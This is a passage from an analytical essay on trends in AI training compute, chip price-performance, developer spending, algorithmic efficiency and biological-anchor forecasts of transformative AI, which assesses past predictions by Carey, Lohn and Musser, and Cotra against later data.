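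Their second argument was that coordinating many processors would make larger models hard to train. Earlier, each processor held a complete copy of the model and worked on its own share of the data. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so engineers had to split each copy across many. Megatron-Turing, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, used 4,480 graphics chips. Copies of the model worked on different data, and each copy occupied 280 chips, with its layers divided among 35 servers and every layer split across eight chips. The processors have to keep exchanging results, and at large scale this can leave many of them idle. Lohn and Musser called the problem "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether splitting models this way could go much further.

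*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and that xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, later reached 200,000. Adding more chips increased the performance of leading systems 1.6-fold a year, and using faster chips contributed about the same increase.

Lohn and Musser imagined GPT-4 as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 chips running for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. OpenAI's model used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI notes that it ran on a cluster of 25,000 chips, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. That is about 2.4 million chip-days, against the 2.8 million that Lohn and Musser projected. Their estimate of chip-days was close,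 but OpenAI ran three times as many chips at once and finished in about a quarter of the time.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Carey, like Lohn and Musser, took price trends from sources that seemed to show chip prices falling more slowly and then levelling off. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years in single-precision (32-bit) operations per second per dollar, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century. The slower rate had been steady since 2011.

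The older rate is less certain than it looks. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites a Wikipedia list of inexpensive machines that also shows a tenfold improvement about every four years. But the list's 2015 price was less than a tenth of any the researchers could find, and they could not confirm it in half an hour of checking. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* calls the list "not necessarily credible" and notes that it mixes theoretical speeds with measured ones.

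Four years later, Lohn and Musser cited Wikipedia's price history as evidence that prices had not fallen since 2017. Their better evidence was that Amazon had not changed its rental prices for graphics chips since at least 2017, nor Google since at least 2019, and that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, delivered only 5 per cent more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor.

But the flat prices were for 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were moving away from. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, and GPT-3 used 16-bit ones, which take half the memory and allow faster calculation. Lohn and Musser reported that such techniques let Nvidia's newest processors train models two to three times faster than in 2017. They expected this source of improvement to run out soon, because models get worse if the numbers are too imprecise.

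Later studies confirm that the measured rate of improvement depends on the number format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations, every 1.67 years for 32-bit operations, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years for the 64-bit operations that many scientific simulations need. Prices doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled more slowly, roughly every 2 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits.

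Performance per dollar has also improved at different rates for different types of chip. In an earlier comparison by Epoch AI, it doubled every 2.46 years across all graphics chips, every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones.

The recent figure of 1.49-fold a year uses yet another measure. Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that buyers spend more on count for more. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold.

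The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone looking only at the first period would have seen another stall. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is 37 times higher. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 1.49-fold a year.

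| Source | What it measures | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Long-run trend over the quarter-century before 2017 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit, 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
| Lohn and Musser | Cloud rental of Nvidia's leading chips, 32-bit, 2017–2020 | Almost no growth |
| Epoch AI | Graphics chips used in machine learning | 2.07 years |
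| Epoch AI | Average AI chip sold, adjusted for number format, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Much of the apparent stall therefore came from the choice of arithmetic. The mistake made little difference to the argument about the 3.4-month trend, because the money to continue that trend would soon have run out under any row of the table. It would matter more in a forecast of slower growth, where chip prices account for more of the result.

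### What developers spent

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold about every 22 months, which is slower than the tenfold rise every 13 to 17 months that Carey expected the trend to require. Spending on single experiments has also stayed below his ceilings. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training all its models in 2025, about a fifth of his ceiling for a company's spending on a single experiment.

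Total spending, however, has passed those ceilings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals cover many experiments and the cost of running finished models for customers, so they are not directly comparable with Carey's $20 billion. Even so, OpenAI's $50 billion is two and a half times that ceiling, which Carey derived from the entire research budgets of two of the world's largest companies.

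Carey's ceiling was too low because he based it on what technology companies already spent and did not allow for large sales of AI itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and investors will lend against growth that fast.

The companies that build data centres are spending even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still be unable to meet demand. Epoch AI, including other builders, expected AI investment to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of US GDP. That is five times the $200 billion that Carey thought a government might spend on one emergency project, although it is worldwide spending across many buildings and users.

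Money may yet limit growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by five large cloud companies would begin to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, forcing them to borrow or draw on reserves. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

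### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip supply is a more immediate constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit, rather than the processors themselves.

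Lohn and Musser warned that demand could push up chip prices. It did in the first months of 2026, when the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30 per cent.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of new chips because the leading developers started with a small share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

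Epoch AI makes the same kind of argument as Carey did eight years earlier, but it compares the needs of two companies with the output of an industry, rather than the cost of one experiment with the budget of one company.

Construction adds a delay of its own. Epoch AI has estimated how long developers must wait for compute at each level of investment:

- Below $30 million, they can rent chips almost at once.
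- Between $30 million and $1 billion, they have to buy chips, which takes about half a year.
- At about $3 billion, they need a new data centre, which takes one to two years.
- Between $10 billion and $30 billion, they need a very large data centre and perhaps a power station, which takes two to three years.
- At about $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

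Each tenfold increase adds about a year. The returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to expand in steps and see how each one pays before funding the next. A longer wait at one step therefore delays all the later ones. Epoch AI calculated that a $1 trillion cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as a simple extrapolation would suggest.

So far developers have moved faster than this analysis assumed. It assumed OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple its spending in 2026. It also cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a large Meta site, while Epoch AI projected in November 2026 that the site would reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. But the average wait for a gigawatt site is still long. Epoch AI, which tracks construction using satellite images and permits, currently puts the time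 from the first visible construction work until a site can draw a gigawatt at 2.1 years.

Neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser treated electricity as a limit on growth. Lohn and Musser mentioned it only in an endnote, as an environmental concern. The largest data centers now use as much power as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average.

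Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The power record has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and the computing record 3.3-fold. The ratio between those rates closely matches the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at roughly 40 per cent.

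So far, the supply of power has affected where developers build data centres more than whether they can build them. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that is about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. The United States and China can supply that much power more easily. Within the United States, developers favour places such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

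### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

The nine-month limit on useful training runs comes from a simple trade-off. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later allows it to use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T that ends on the fixed date achieves a total proportional to

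T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses estimates that algorithms improve threefold per year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. Faster progress makes the ideal run shorter because the run's algorithms and hardware go out of date sooner.

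The estimate is uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for the longest sensible run is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the interval for when developers will reach that length is August 2025 to September 2029, with a central estimate of May 2027. A developer that can add new chips during a run also has less reason to delay starting it. But if runs do stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 6.5.

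### Slower growth, but no turn away from scale

Carey was right that the 3.4-month doubling trend had to end, as were Lohn and Musser. The projected cost grew so quickly that a tenfold error in almost any input would have moved their deadline by only about a year. But because the result barely depends on assumptions about budgets, prices or chip numbers, it gives little information about how fast compute will grow once the trend has ended.

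The second conclusion depended on that rate, which Lohn and Musser did not estimate. They hedged their forecast, saying that compute would keep growing, that its growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly, and that the field would need only a "partial re-orientation" away from scale. But they also expected progress to rest "far more" on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they thought this shift had already begun. GPT-4 had been slow to arrive, and they suggested that OpenAI had turned from building larger models to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes code. They also pointed to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made great advances in predicting protein shapes after a few weeks of training on 16 processors.

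OpenAI released GPT-4 the following year, with about 67 times the training compute of GPT-3. Spending then rose as described above, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still summarised the causes of AI progress as "dominated by scale". Algorithms also improved, but developers used the improvements alongside more compute rather than instead of it. Growth of fivefold a year is still fast, though slower than a trend of more than elevenfold.

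The failed forecast weakened some of the policy advice that Lohn and Musser drew from it. They told governments to attract talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". Skilled people were needed to solve the coordination problem, but the developers that pulled ahead also outspent their rivals. Lohn and Musser also urged governments to protect other researchers' access, because they worried that a few organisations with very large budgets would control the most capable models. This advice has aged better, because continued scaling increased the danger. According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

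The limits also affect the case for urgency. In the earlier illustration, a dangerous system needs a thousand times today's training compute and preparation takes ten years. If growth drops to 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new chips, compute grows a thousandfold in about 7.5 years, and preparation that starts today still finishes too late. If spending stopped rising now and only chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, the same increase would take about 17 years, leaving about seven years to spare. If fivefold growth lasts two more years and spending then levels off, the increase takes about 11 years, leaving about one year to spare. Under these assumptions, whether there is time to prepare depends mainly on how long AI companies can keep increasing their budgets.

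## Getting the same result with less computation

Chips and budgets determine how much computation a developer can afford, but the result also depends on the algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computation to reach the same level of performance. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) compared computation to money that needs adjusting for inflation, because the same amount of computation could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

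Rising efficiency supports two arguments for safety work. Dangerous abilities could spread as they require less computation, and AI could keep improving even if hardware stopped improving.

### Measuring against AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later networks needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained the later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each used before it reached that level. They calculated this from the work per image and the number of passes through the data, much as OpenAI had for AlexNet.

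EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to get the same result, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the training data and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it needed only 4.3 times less computation overall. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold in that time.

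The exact figure depends heavily on how the networks were trained and compared. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the newer networks' learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, and this often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticised the method as sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold.

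Even so, 44-fold probably understates progress at the frontier, because AlexNet's accuracy was an old and easy target. The measurement begins only after some system has reached the target, so it leaves out the ideas that made the target reachable. Hernandez and Brown gave the example of enlarging DQN, the Atari program, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. That could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, but a comparison that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction. Developers had also tuned the newer networks for higher accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level with little compute. Progress was faster in translation, a more active field at the time. In 2017 the transformer surpassed a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which implies that the compute needed halved about every six months.

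Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Hernandez and Brown combined OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in training compute with a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. Arden Koehler presented the two figures side by side in her interview with Hernandez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy drew on the 16-month figure in forecasting when AI would transform the world. OpenAI declined to predict whether the trend would last, and described its results as only "a modest update" towards a future with powerful AI.

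### Language models

Most later work concerns language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data. In simplified form, their version is

error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

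Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The exponential terms make each parameter and each word of text count for more as algorithms improve. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(a+b) a year. The computation needed for a given error therefore halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

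Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to get the same result halves every 8.4 months, close to the nine months an earlier study found for image classifiers. This is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people often round to threefold. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better algorithms and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe to estimate how much extra compute improves a model, and counts any further improvement at the frontier as algorithmic. The central estimate is a sixfold gain a year. But Meta's Llama 2 models alone give fourfold and its Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range runs from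 no gain to 50-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether there is a single rate to measure. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade. Ho and colleagues had called this a naive extrapolation, since they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of such a gain by removing innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by only 7.9-fold compared with the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for other innovations still left the total below 100-fold.

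Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments with larger models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and other innovations a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

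If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from two discoveries that helped more as developers used more computation. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have provided. However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

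### Two falling costs and a rising one

Claims that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive often mix up three quantities. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance is falling, and so is the price of running a model at that level, but the cost of the best model is rising.

The price of running a model has fallen fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

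In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, while a steady 13-fold annual decline would have cut it only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

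The price therefore reflects competition and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that excludes hardware improvements. Under that estimate, the computation needed to reach a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell about 3.2-fold a year. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

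A typical buyer may see much less of the saving. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of a given level of quality only about halved each year in 2025 and 2026. The gap is probably partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, while Zhu followed prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, used more text per task, cancelling out the lower price of each piece of text.

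| Quantity | Yearly change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | Falls about 3-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| Price of running a model at a fixed level | Falls about 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Cost of training the best model | Rises about 3.5-fold | Epoch AI |

Suppose the best model today cost $100 million to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure, matching that model would cost about $22 million next year and $1.1 million in three years. By then the best model would cost about $4.3 billion. Running the best models on the hardest tasks is expensive too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often require more steps, and that a company can't spread the cost of running them over many users, as it can with training.

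### Do dangerous abilities spread?

The first AI system with a given dangerous ability is likely to be expensive, so only a few companies will have it. If the cost of that ability falls several-fold every year, small groups will eventually afford it. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies this argument to training, citing estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Unless governments kept lowering their legal compute thresholds, dangerous models would fall below them, and later developers could train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute.

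So far, the evidence that AI capabilities are spreading is much stronger for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several performance measures. Anyone can download these models, so users don't have to pay to train them. General benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities, but a model that can do something harmful could spread in the same way.

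Training a comparable model from scratch on a small budget may still be difficult. Ho and colleagues reported no compelling evidence that applying every modern innovation could make extremely small models match much larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small developers benefit least from new algorithms. For now, how quickly an ability spreads probably depends more on whether a large developer releases its model than on the falling cost of training a new one.

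### Could AI improve without better hardware?

Better algorithms can raise capability even if the supply of chips stays the same, provided capability depends on effective compute. In the earlier illustration, preparation takes ten years, and a thousandfold increase in compute takes 17 years if spending is frozen and only chips improve. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 4.6 years, more than five years before preparation is finished. If algorithms improve only about 1.3-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small training runs, it takes roughly ten years.

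The historical record doesn't show which figure is right, because hardware has not stalled and training budgets have kept growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms alone would raise the best models' capability score by 0.3 points a year at fixed training compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual score rose by about 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. These numbers suggest that algorithms account for a large share of progress, but all of them come from a period when developers could test new ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if compute stopped growing, developers would find it harder to benefit from such ideas, and even to discover them, since some look unimpressive in small models.

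Reasoning models are the best recent example of progress without a larger initial training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute. But reasoning models need more computation each time someone uses them, so they did not remove the need for chips.

A more extreme possibility is that AI systems speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion and derives two conditions for it. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. Each doubling of research effort must also more than double how much research AI can do with the same compute. Otherwise, each round of improvement adds less research capacity than the next round requires.

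Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over tasks fast enough, but the efficiency condition is very close to the line:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both growth rates are logarithmic, and 0.92 corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain each year. An explosion requires returns above 1, and their 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model omits the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research. Uncertainty about efficiency growth contributes more to the uncertainty of the result than all the other inputs combined.

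The exact rate of efficiency growth matters far more to the case for an explosion than to the simpler claim that AI can improve without better hardware. If efficiency grew half as fast as Tadepalli estimates, the same hardware would still support better AI each year, but the efficiency returns would drop to about 0.53, too low for progress to sustain itself.

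## Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI

A growth rate for compute, even one that includes better algorithms, gives no date for human-level AI. A forecaster also needs a threshold, meaning an amount of training compute that would be enough. The time to reach it is then

years = log10(threshold / today's effective compute) / log10(yearly growth)

Advocates usually based their estimates on the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence. Forecasters can use the brain's speed to estimate the computation needed to run a comparable model, but training one takes far more. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years. Forecasters must therefore also estimate how much experience a brain-sized model would need.

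### A simulated childhood

Carey's 2018 post on when the 3.4-month trend would become unaffordable also included a simple estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI. He assumed that an AI would need as much computation as simulating a brain from birth to age eighteen. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the speed required, with a median of 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Running at that speed for eighteen years, or 6,570 days, takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Carey thought the median roughly matched a detailed simulation of 10^11 neurons, but at his figure of 1.2 million operations a second per neuron, that simulation would require only 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second, about an eighth of the median.

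AlphaGo Zero, the largest known training run at the time, had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Carey calculated that the trend would close this 3,500-fold gap within three and a half years, but it took about eight. Grok 4 fell just short in July 2025 with 5.8 million, and GPT-6 Astra passed the milestone in September 2026 with roughly 11 million (nearly 10^27 FLOP).

According to Carey, an AI with that much computation should learn what an eighteen-year-old can do if it uses computation and data as efficiently as a person does, starts with similar built-in knowledge, and learns from similar data. Language models do not meet these conditions. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, for example.

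The brain estimates also varied, from 3 × 10^13 operations a second to 10^25 for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry. The resulting thresholds ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days.

Carey considered two more demanding milestones. AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to surpass people at Go. At an hour a game, that is about 285 years of play, and simulating a brain for that long would take about 100 million petaflop/s-days. Simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years, to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days. Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than repeating evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm, but he could not say whether it would come before or after the Go milestone.

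### Open Philanthropy's 10 per cent

Open Philanthropy had reached its view on AI without any such threshold. In a 2016 blog post, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10 per cent. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

A reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes Karnofsky's reasons. He cited rapid recent progress in deep learning. He also thought a few general methods might work across a very wide range of intellectual tasks, since the brain may reuse a small set of algorithms. He had relied on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned that they were friends, early in their careers and not representative of researchers.

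The case therefore rested on expert judgement and the size of the stakes, and did not depend on any measured growth rate. A 10 per cent chance of so large a change within two decades was enough to justify spending on it.

### Cotra's six anchors

Four years later, Open Philanthropy had a much more detailed model. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and when that much compute would become affordable. It defined transformative AI as software that could raise the world economy's growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent.

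For half of her anchors, Cotra treated the future model as a very large neural network of the existing kind. Her formula was

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a subjective second, the amount of experience a person has in a second. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second and assumed that an artificial model would need ten times as many, or 10^16. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples. Because α is about 0.8, larger models need more examples, but not quite in proportion to their size.

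H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after each word, while a model learning to run a company might not get any for months. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into three anchors.

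According to a reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her median number of training examples was 22 trillion. For the short horizon, typically 32 seconds, the formula gives a rough total of 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with Cotra's median of 10^31. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raised her median by about three and a half orders of magnitude.

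She took the other three anchors more directly from biology:

- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 32 years performs about 10^24 in total. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because artificial systems learn less efficiently and because evolution gives babies a head start.
- **Genome.** The model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, but needs a horizon of years. Cotra doubted this one. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so a mouse-sized model that learned new video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had built one.
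- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, and Cotra put their combined brain activity at around 3 × 10^24 operations a second. The total is roughly 10^41.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
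| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The median for the lifetime anchor started at 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then reduced the probability of any requirement below that level, and ruled out anything below 10^23, the compute of the largest training run of 2019. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative model already. This reasoning moved the median to 10^28 and helped persuade her to give the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

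Carey's childhood milestone, converted to FLOP, is about 6 × 10^26, close to Cotra's original lifetime median. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Carey's estimate of the brain's speed was a thousand times higher than Cotra's, which offsets Cotra's assumption that a machine would learn a thousand times less efficiently than a brain.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave a 10 per cent probability that even the evolution anchor was too low, but thought someone could defend 25 per cent. She put the probability that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough at 80 per cent, but could see how another person might say one in three.

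### From requirements to a date

The requirements were one of four components. The other three were forecasts of algorithmic progress, of the price of computation, and of how much a developer would spend on one training run. For any future year, the model works as follows:

1. Multiply the largest plausible budget by the FLOP that a dollar will buy. This gives the affordable compute.
2. Reduce each anchor's requirement to allow for better algorithms.
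3. For each anchor, find the probability that the reduced requirement is no more than the affordable compute.
4. Multiply these probabilities by the weights and add them up.

The sum is the probability that a transformative model is affordable by that year. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a curve, which Epoch AI summarises as 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's own rounded median was 2050. Her model gives no date for the 10 per cent of cases in which every anchor is too low, because she assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

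Cotra's forecast of affordable compute was good. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years, so the run would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The match was partly luck, since she concluded in 2022 that her 2020 figure was almost ten times too low. At the corrected price, $1 billion would have bought far more compute than any developer used in 2025.

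Other forecasters did worse. According to another reply to Yudkowsky's post, a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and only $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gave a central estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025. Its upper limit was 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

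Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she released the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*. The report was still a draft in 2021, when she discussed it in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview on the AXRP podcast.

### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing most of the work, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent.

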